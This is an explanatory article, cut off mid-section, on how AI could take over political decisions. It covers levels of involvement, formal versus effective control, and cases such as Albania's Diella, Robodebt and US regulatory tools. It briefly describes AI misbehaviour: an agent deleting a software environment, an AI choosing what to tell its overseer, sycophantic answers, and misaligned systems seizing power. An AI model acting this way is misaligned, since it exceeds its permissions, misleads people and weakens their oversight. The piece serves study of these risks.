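# Could AI take over political decision making?

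## What would count as AI taking over political decisions?

In a takeover of political decision making by artificial intelligence (AI), AI systems would determine what a government does instead of people. People who worry about this use the word "takeover" for quite different events, so they can easily misunderstand one another. Some picture officials who sign whatever a computer recommends, others a public that comes to prefer a machine to a parliament, and others software that seizes a state by itself.

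Political decisions are the choices that set laws, budgets, public policy and the use of force. Routine administration applies those choices to particular cases, such as renewing a driving licence, calculating a pension or paying an invoice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the decisions of any organisation along similar lines. Strategic decisions are long-term, loosely defined and hard to prove wrong at the time. Operational decisions follow a procedure and their errors usually show quickly, and tactical decisions lie in between. Most political decisions are strategic. A mistake in defence policy can take a decade to come to light, whereas a wrong pension payment may be noticed within a month. The line between political decisions and administration is blurred, because an official who sets the score at which software flags a benefit claim as suspicious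 is also making policy.

Many of the systems at issue are language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to respond in ways they approve of. The trained model can summarise a report, draft a bill or recommend a policy. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent can log in and cancel an order, for example, rather than just tell a clerk how to do it, so its mistakes take effect directly. Chin and colleagues cite Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that in December 2025 deleted and rewrote a software environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

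A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, though it need not be malicious or conscious. Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow, is a mild case.

### Formal authority and effective control

A minister who signs a decree holds formal authority, the legal right to make the decision. Effective control is the practical ability to determine the decision and to correct it. The distinction is much older than AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, who separated the right to issue a command from the probability that anybody obeys it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled a version of it in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, and noted that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive's decisions.

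In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that initially look alike. The superior studies the options and learns their true value with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior learns the values, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate's preference therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, although the superior could legally reverse it every time. Suppose a minister understands the options in one decision in ten and her adviser in nine in ten. The adviser then settles 81 per cent of the decisions and the minister 10 per cent, and no action is taken on the remaining 9 per cent.

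How much the minister loses depends on how closely her aims match the adviser's. This congruence, α, is the fraction of her best possible gain that she can expect from the adviser's favourite project. When α is 0.9, she still gets about 83 per cent of that best gain on average, before counting her effort, compared with about 34 per cent when α is 0.3. Her control is equally small in both cases. A loss of control can go unnoticed for years when results are good, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

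*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) was early in applying this distinction to people and machines. It speculated that a strategic AI might choose what to tell its overseer based on what it believed the overseer already knew.

Ministers have always worked this way with their civil servants, so AI should be compared with civil servants, not with a minister who personally decides everything. A minister can question a civil servant, change the incentives or bring in somebody else. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an organisation renting a commercial language model lacks part of that power, because the vendor fixes the model's values in training and the customer can adjust only the instructions and the workflow around it. Park compared versions of Llama, Meta's model, before and after such training, and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation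 when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. The scenarios came from management, and the finding doesn't cover a government that trains its own model. But a ministry probably faces the same limits if it buys the same product as a bank.

The law can keep formal authority with officials, but a court ruling can't give them the time or knowledge to check what an AI tool produces. Albania's Constitutional Court, ruling on the country's "AI minister", held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, according to the news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

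### Four levels of involvement

AI can take part in a decision at four levels:

1. AI informs.
2. AI drafts or recommends.
3. AI decides and people can overrule it.
4. AI decides and people can no longer overrule it in practice.

When a transport ministry commissions a road, deciding which town gets it and what criteria to use for judging bids is political. Choosing the winning bid is administrative, as long as officials apply the criteria that ministers and parliament have set.

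At level 1, the software summarises the bids, tabulates the prices and notes that one bidder has gone bankrupt abroad. Officials score the bids and the minister signs. Some influence has already shifted to the software, because if its summary leaves out a bidder's safety record, the officials may never score it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams, observes that an actor who controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

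At level 2, the software ranks the six bids and drafts the award letter, including the reasons for the choice. Officials may reject the ranking, but they then need reasons of their own, while the software's draft is already finished. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which grades AI agents on a five-step scale of permitted autonomy, places advice on the second step and warns that flawed advice can degrade human decisions even though the agent takes no action itself.

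At level 3, the software awards the contract and notifies the bidders, and an official has ten days to step in. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a human approves each decision before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people who approve each case start rubber-stamping as the volume rises, and that supervision from a distance depends on vigilance, which fades.

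Level 4 can occur while the official still has a legal veto. For example, a minister may still sign each contract award, but the engineers who could evaluate a bid have retired, and the payment system accepts awards only in the format that the software produces. A manual award would take a year, and the losing bidders would challenge it in court, where nobody in the ministry could defend the reasoning.

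The test that separates level 3 from level 4 is whether overruling the system changes the outcome. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that human authority is effective only if human choices shape the outcome. For example, when a doctor disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion and revises it, the revised result must take effect. In the ministry, an official could test this by reversing an award and seeing whether the other firm builds the road.

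*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers another scale, with five levels defined by the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. It treats autonomy as a deliberate choice by the developer. That suits product design, but a government can reach level 4 without anybody choosing it, through retirements, budget cuts and habit. The organisation chart is therefore a poor guide to the level a government has reached. A ministry whose rules describe level 2 is working at level 3 if officials accept every recommendation unread, and at level 4 once they have no alternative.

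Level 4 in road contracts would be a serious failure of administration but not yet a takeover of politics, because parliament could still stop building roads. A full takeover means level 4 in political decisions about what the law is, where the money goes and when the state uses force. If people still make those decisions and AI shapes them through existing systems or modest extensions of those systems, that is better described as near-term influence.

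### Who can lose control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom define control. They define it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals", and they name four conditions for it. To meet them, a legislature that wants safer roads for the same money must first be able to set that goal, and to change it if it proves mistaken. Second, it needs a working loop of observation, decision and action, in which accident figures come in, members vote, the ministry acts and new figures follow. Third, it needs enough capacity to handle whatever arrives, which a committee of twelve may not have if it receives ten thousand machine-written submissions. Fourth, the bodies beneath it must pursue goals that serve its own.

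Some social theorists deny that anybody controls a political system and argue that outsiders can only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative these theorists recommend, watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, is very close to an imperfect form of control. They add that without the concept of control, nobody could describe the difference between an institution that can steer towards its goals and one that cannot.

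Their definition is so broad that a parliament loses some control whenever a flood wrecks its budget. Most of the literature they review uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people cannot control or oversee AI systems. The narrow sense works better for judging a takeover. In that sense, people have lost control when they cannot correct, overrule or remove the AI systems that govern outcomes. The broad definition is still useful because applying it means specifying who has lost control and at what level. For example, a ministry that cannot explain one award may still run its roads programme well.

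Several parties can lose control over political decisions. Ministers lose it when they can no longer get a decision changed inside their own departments. Legislators can lose it while ministers keep it, for instance if a minister configures the software and parliament cannot find out how. Citizens lose it when elections no longer affect what the state does. The state as a whole loses it when none of its institutions can change the outcome, though an outside company or a foreign government might be able to.

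When AI causes one group to lose control over political decisions, another group often gains it. In a democracy, voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, and Chin and colleagues note that those in power can use AI to restrain voters instead. *The Authority Resolution Framework* similarly argues that, within organisations, an AI agent is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, permitted actions and data, because it lacks the ambitions that human subordinates have and their tendency to disobey. This assumes that the agent does what the person configuring it intends. If the agent is misaligned, that person may lose control as well.

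All parties can also lose together without any machine gaining power. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held 88 per cent of the market for businesses' access to language models in 2025. If a state's ministries, courts and opposition parties all relied on the same few models, one fault could mislead them all at the same time.

### Routes to a takeover

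Six ways that AI could take over political decisions recur in the debate. Officials may rely on AI advice so heavily that their approval becomes a formality. AI may influence voters, and through them the people who hold office. The public or its representatives may choose to hand decisions to AI because they believe it would govern better. Governments may stop listening to their citizens once they no longer need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is the political side of what researchers call gradual disempowerment. A small group may use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately, in an AI-enabled coup. Or misaligned AI systems may seize power themselves, against the wishes of everyone who built or bought them.

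### Two questions in one

A route can be both "near-term" and "speculative", though people often sort these routes as if the words were opposites. "Near-term" describes when something could happen, while a scenario is speculative if it rests on capabilities or behaviour that nobody has yet seen, whatever its expected date.

War is a case where AI could soon take over political decisions, though no one has observed it doing so. Chin and colleagues discuss Erskine and Miller's work on AI systems that influence a state's decisions about whether and when to fight. Erskine and Miller stress that they mean existing systems. An American general has said that he consults ChatGPT on command decisions. Yet Chin and colleagues find no evidence so far that AI has driven human decisions towards conflict. Secrecy might partly explain the lack of evidence, but it doesn't show that AI has had this effect.

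Human skills erode slowly when people rely on AI, and this is already visible. Chin and colleagues cite research on endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel, which found that their detection rate fell after continuous use of AI. They also report randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On a test with fractions, these people solved 57 per cent of the problems, against 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Chin and colleagues expect humanity to lose control gradually, as people delegate many local decisions to AI, often for reasons that are rational in each case. The measurements come from clinics and tests, and nobody has run an equivalent trial in a finance ministry, so they show that the first step of the process is real but not how far it goes in government.

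## What do governments already let automated systems decide?

Governments already let automated systems decide many administrative matters, such as whether a person owes the state money. In political decisions, the documented uses of AI are limited to advising and drafting, although ministers have announced uses that go well beyond this.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system the title of minister. The system, Diella, began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that citizens had been able to request documents from it since April 2025. Someone who asks for a family certificate receives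 it within seconds, with a digital seal.

Presidential decree 331 of 12 September named Edi Rama prime minister, and decree 333 of 15 September named his cabinet. Both also made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of AI, as *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* recounts. On paper, then, the decrees gave the software itself no powers.

The public statements about Diella's job were hard to reconcile. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free". That would be at least level 3, where AI decides and people can overrule it. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reported that Rama also insisted he was not delegating final decisions, and that the software would process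 data and supply quick answers. Kaso described a role in between, at level 2, in which AI would draft the terms of reference, assess what criteria bidders should meet and estimate a maximum price. The person who accepted a suggestion would remain responsible for it.

Even Kaso's version could give the software a lot of influence, because those steps can determine who wins a tender before any bids arrive. If the draft criteria for a bridge require ten years' experience with one type of steel deck, and only one firm has it, officials will have only one eligible bid to score.

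So far, nobody appears to have publicly identified a tender that Diella decided. In March 2026, Rama set 2027 as the deadline for AI-based procurement, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). By May, Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and Rama said that construction of the system could begin, as Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reported. Almost a year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development, and the network's reporters could not establish Diella's role in tenders, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

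The plan had become more modest by November 2026. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to gather paperwork for every bid. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". This right matters more than the minister's title, because without it a losing bidder would have to trust the result.

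Diella's documented work is with citizens. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, published by 24 Ore, reports government figures of more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and more than 160,000 documents issued with Diella's help. These services are useful, but retrieving a certificate from a register involves hardly any judgement.

### The case against Diella's operators

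In December 2025 prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which drew on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). The authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The two officials face charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but as of August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted or convicted.

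Prosecutors also suspect the group behind the tender scheme of arranging a kidnapping, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*. In August 2025, men in a car with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur. He later said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

None of this shows corruption in Diella itself. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. But the case weakens Rama's main argument, that software has no friends to favour and Albania is "a country of cousins", because the people who choose the software's data and criteria still have friends and relatives. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation, told OCCRP that the main issue is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity.

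A central system could make favouritism easier. An insider who wants contracts to go to a friend now has to influence one evaluation panel after another, but in a central system he might only need to change one eligibility rule. A single system could also be easier to audit, if the operator kept honest records and let the auditor see them.

Rama says that ministers no longer have any role in tenders because a central purchasing operator now runs them. According to Kosmo, AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister. Kosmo also quotes Rama as calling Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father". If the procurement system works as planned, much of the control that ministries give up could pass to people around the prime minister. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned in El País of a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses.

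### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to remove the virtual minister from both decrees. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law, and that only a real person can be a minister. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. It said it had no earlier case on AI to follow.

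The full text of the announcement, in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), sets out three possible grounds for hearing the case, and the court found that none applied:

- The court may review general rules, but the disputed clauses concerned one individual, the prime minister.
- It may settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it.
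- It may examine whether an office-holder is eligible, but the decrees did not create an office-holder whose eligibility it could examine.

The court explained the last point in the reasons it published on 9 November. Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so the eligibility rules for ministers do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own, according to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court agreed with the opposition that software cannot hold office, and this was part of the reason the opposition lost.

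The court also requires any public body that uses AI to have a clear and predictable legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias and a way to suspend the system if somebody may have tampered with its data (Radio Nacional, 2026). Responsibility always stays with the body or official that legally holds the power. Like the court's principle that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, these conditions protect formal authority quite well. Only oversight and suspension affect who has effective control, and both depend on officials understanding the system well enough to know when to stop it.

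Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the clauses down because, in their view, a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, and that the government could not excuse this as a matter of image. A judge in the majority wrote separately that the court should have stopped after finding that the clauses were not general rules, since nobody had asked it to go further.

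The dissenters have a point, because the majority's reading lets a government call a program a minister as long as the program legally isn't one, and a citizen who loses a contract may not know the difference. But during the debate over the appointment, the opposition had also asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if the minister made a mistake. Under the ruling, the official or body holding the legal power remains accountable, so Albanian officials cannot lawfully blame Diella for a decision.

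### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning, to claim repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. It did far more damage than Diella has been shown to do. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

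The scheme compared two sets of income records. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, because the payment for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. The tax office held figures from employers, which often covered a whole year. When the two didn't match, the welfare agency wrote to the person asking for an explanation. If the person didn't answer, or could no longer find payslips that might be several years old, the program divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

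Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13, truthfully reporting no income. The program divides her A$26,000 in earnings by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450, so the program bills her A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

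Every number the program received in this example was correct, but it wrongly calculated the debt as if she had earned her money evenly, which people who move on and off benefits often don't. Before the scheme, an official would normally have investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for the missing details. Robodebt removed most of that work and left the recipient to disprove the debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

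The Royal Commission found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against the method. The department did not appeal, and because those rulings were not published, other recipients could not rely on them. The commission also took evidence from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

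The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019 and stopped the practice. It announced refunds of A$721 million the following year. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

Robodebt operated at level 3. Staff could cancel a debt, and some recipients got theirs cancelled, but staff had little reason to review a case unless somebody complained. It never reached level 4, because ministers could have ended it at any time and eventually did. The people who approved the formula made a political decision about how much proof the state needs before it claims a debt. Robodebt is good evidence that automation can spread one bad decision across a whole population before anybody corrects it, but not that machines take power from ministers.

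### Drafting and reviewing laws

AI comes closer to political decisions when officials use it on the text of laws. Ukraine has been testing a system that reviews draft government decisions. 24 Kanal's *Як штучний інтелект допомагає владі та які наслідки це матиме для держави?* summarises an interview in which Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, described it. For each draft, the system fills in a table showing who would gain (the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular business) and whether the effects on citizens and on businesses would be positive, neutral or negative.

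The ministry wants every bill in parliament and every cabinet decision to eventually have such a brief, which it would send to the prime minister and the speaker before final approval. As of April 2026, the system was still in testing and its results were not fully reliable. The ministry says people will still make the final decisions.

This is level 1, where AI informs, but the table could still influence decisions. Whether a rise in fuel duty is "negative for citizens" depends on whether one counts the price of petrol, the hospitals that the tax pays for, or both. A prime minister with forty items on the agenda may read only the rating. The software could also expose a clause written to favour one company, which a tired official would miss. The ministry has suggested that it is technically possible for AI to propose a national budget that delivers 2 per cent growth, preserves military spending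 and raises soldiers' pay. That would move AI to level 2 on one of the most political decisions a state makes, although people would still have chosen the targets.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a broader programme, run by a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office is to link federal and local laws to court judgments and public services, so that AI can track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected to make laws 70 per cent faster. That forecast doesn't show whether the laws would be better, or how often officials would reject the software's proposals.

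The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to sort through about 200,000 US federal regulations and mark those that no statute required. DOGE suggested in a presentation that about half could be eliminated. According to the presentation, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the housing department in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times. By November 2025, DOGE no longer existed as a central body, according to Reuters.

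The tool's test was a political choice. A rule that no statute requires may still be useful, since legislatures often let agencies decide how to reach a goal. For example, a law might require safe housing without mentioning smoke alarms. A tool that checks only whether the statute requires each rule would mark an agency's smoke alarm rule for deletion, even if it interpreted the law correctly.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. A presenter had told staff that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, and the department's general counsel said that the rules needed only to be "good enough". The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Both American projects are at level 2. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and give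 reasons that a court can review, so people have several chances to object. Those safeguards work only if somebody in the agency understands the reasons, which is harder when AI can produce in minutes a draft that takes weeks to check properly.

### Advisers to cabinets and leaders

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. An advisory member has no vote, so the system would be at level 1 if it supplies analysis and level 2 if it recommends a course of action. As with Diella, the title alone isn't evidence of influence. Evidence would be a cabinet decision that changed because of the system's advice, together with a record of what ministers would otherwise have done.

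Individual leaders can consult a chatbot without a decree. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat quite often for a second opinion, for instance by asking what others had done or whether he should consider the opposite view. His spokesman said he did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Swedes had not voted for Kristersson's human advisers either, but those advisers work for him, while a private company trains and runs the chatbot.

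Records of such conversations rarely become public. In Britain, New Scientist used freedom of information law in 2025 to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These are fairly mundane level 1 uses. They are little guide to what a leader might ask during a crisis, or how much the answer would influence the decision.

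A few candidates have gone further and offered voters an AI representative. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. The same year, Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British parliament as "AI Steve", an avatar that would talk to constituents and help shape his policies. Miller won 327 votes and Endacott 179. If Miller had won, he would have held the office himself and could have ignored VIC, so his promise amounted to level 3 at most.

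| Case | Level | Who can overrule | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, citizen services | 3, routine administration | AKSHI and the responsible officials | Over 160,000 documents issued with its help, by the government's count |
| Diella, public tenders | First announced as 3; planned as 2 | The responsible officials, and bidders through manual checks | No publicly identified tender decision |
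| Robodebt (ended 2019) | 3 | Agency staff, tribunals, courts, ministers | Unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people |
| Ukraine's review of draft decisions | 1 | Cabinet and parliament | In testing by April 2026 |
| Emirati law drafting | 2 | Officials and cabinet | Official forecast of 70 per cent faster lawmaking |
| Emirati cabinet adviser | 1 or 2 | Cabinet | Announced to start in January 2026; the announcement gives no evidence of influence |
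| US regulations | 2 | Agency heads and courts | 1,083 sections reviewed at the housing department, by DOGE's account; an aviation rule drafted |
| Leaders' use of chatbots | 1 | The leader | Leaders' own accounts and one minister's records |
| AI candidates | Promised as 3 at most | The human candidate, if elected | None elected in the two 2024 contests |

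## Can officials keep their authority and lose control to AI advisers?

At levels 1 and 2, where AI informs or recommends, a person still signs every decision but can lose control anyway, because most of the work that determines a decision happens before they sign it.

Suppose a minister has to spend a flood budget. Her department holds 3,000 documents on the subject, and she will read perhaps 20 pages. Somebody has to select the evidence and can leave out the survey of a river that floods every ten years. Somebody then turns the evidence into options. If the options are a sea wall at three different heights, she is unlikely to think of moving the village inland. Finally, somebody sets the default, which is what happens if she just signs. Approving the medium wall takes her a minute because the letter is already written, whereas any other choice means sending the paper back and waiting three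 weeks. Her signature is lawful, and the ministry is still formally at level 2 even if a language model did all three jobs.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that this slow drift is a more immediate danger than a sudden loss of control, and looks to imperial China to explain how the drift happens. Emperors had the final say on everything but couldn't read everything, so they depended on the people who handled the documents.

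### The emperor's secretaries

Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, once brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The emperor could still give orders afterward, but it had become too dangerous for officials to tell him the truth.

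Niu compares this to the way developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rate highly. Because people tend to like confident answers that agree with them, the model can learn to repeat users' opinions back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. A minister who asks whether her sea wall is a good idea may get a well-written answer saying that it is. The comparison is loose, because everyone at the Qin court knew the deer wasn't a horse, whereas the minister may not know that the answer depended on how she phrased the question.

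Under the Tang dynasty, control passed to the palace eunuchs who carried the emperor's messages. Emperors began using them as messengers after the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, because the civil service was too slow in getting orders to their generals. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which let them influence his decisions without forging anything. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, the news couldn't influence that decision.

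In a modern office, search software can have the same power. Many AI systems first search an archive and pass only the top-ranked documents to the language model. The software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how closely their numbers match the question's. If the minister asks about "flood defences", an engineer's note on "managed retreat from the coast" may rank thirtieth, while the model receives only the top ten. She could check all ten sources and still not know that the note existed.

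In Niu's last case, the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself, which left him with more paperwork than one man could handle. Grand secretaries took over the reading and attached a slip with a draft reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, but according to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Rejecting a draft meant working out a new answer from scratch.

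An official today has another reason to accept the draft. If she overrules the AI and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the software. Niu also cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu attributes the error more to the effort of checking than to the lawyer. The other side's lawyers soon discovered the problem because they looked for the cases and couldn't find them, but few government memos have an opponent who is paid to check the references.

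Niu chose these episodes because each isolates one mechanism, so they show how control can shift, but not how often it does. Emperors also sometimes took control back. After the powerful grand secretary Zhang Juzheng died in 1582, the Wanli Emperor stripped him of his titles and seized his family's property.

### More advice than anybody can check

The verification gap is the difference between how much an adviser produces and how much the decision maker can check. Suppose a benefits office receives 200 AI recommendations a day, and ten of them are wrong. If each check takes 30 minutes, five staff can check 80 recommendations in an eight-hour day. If they choose those 80 at random and check them perfectly, they will find four of the ten errors on average and miss the other six. Checking all 200 would take 100 hours a day, or 13 staff, and the AI would then save very little labour.

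A better model narrows the gap. With an error rate of 1 per cent, only about one error a day would get past the same five people. But each of them would find a mistake only about once in six working days, and people who keep finding nothing stop looking hard. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose review of the research Niu cites, explain this as officials might, saying that attention is scarce and it is sensible to give less of it to a machine that rarely fails. The office will also be tempted to give the same five people more cases. At 1,000 recommendations a day, there would again be ten errors, and about nine would get through.

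### Do officials defer to machines?

The calculation assumes that staff judge each case they check on its merits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make the result worse. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, people in a simulated flight task followed automated advice even when their other instruments contradicted it.

Experiments on public officials are less alarming. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction to use in a personnel decision. They told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow it when told it came from an algorithm. Two earlier experiments with members of the public found the same. In one of them, participants followed advice more readily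 when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether the source was an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not do this, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had just been in the Dutch news.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own judgement, and that adding an explanation made no difference. In a randomised trial at a court in Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that giving a judge an algorithm's risk scores had little overall effect on decisions about releasing defendants before trial.

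Officials don't simply obey AI advisers, but ignoring good advice, or following only advice they already agree with, is also a poor way to check it. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI support. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The participants were not public officials, but the law often relies on people in both kinds of job to catch such errors.

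The experiments with officials and judges tested advice in the form of predictions and scores, whereas a current language model can write three persuasive pages in support of its recommendation. The experiments covered single decisions of the kind participants normally make at work, and the Dutch ones used hypothetical cases. They don't show how a tired official would behave after receiving hundreds of good drafts in a row.

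### Evidence from private conversations

There is far more evidence on how people use chatbots in private. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and the other two at the University of Toronto. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

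In one of their examples, a man is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot could convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure him into the view that economic needs come first, although he doesn't really believe that. Or he could ask it to write his comment to the planning authority, and it could misstate his position.

Sharma and colleagues used software to rate each conversation for its potential to do such things, because they usually couldn't see what the person did next. The most common severe type, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users sent feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between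 late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were sending feedback.

We can't infer from these figures how often ministers defer to chatbots, because the sample contains consumer accounts and the researchers saw one conversation at a time. A ministry also has lawyers and colleagues who might catch a bad idea, though its deadlines make deference more likely. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a ministry that judges its AI adviser by asking staff whether they like it may miss the problem or even reward it.

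### Why recorded failures may be rare

Niu suggests that well-organised digital administrations could absorb failures before anyone outside notices them, so there might be few public failures even if AI advisers were already misleading governments. Niu tested whether the data fit this explanation.

The test covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue compiled largely from news reports, contained at least one AI failure. Niu compared this with the country's score for online public services in the United Nations' e-government index from the year before. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries can't explain the result, and it allows for a general trend over the years.

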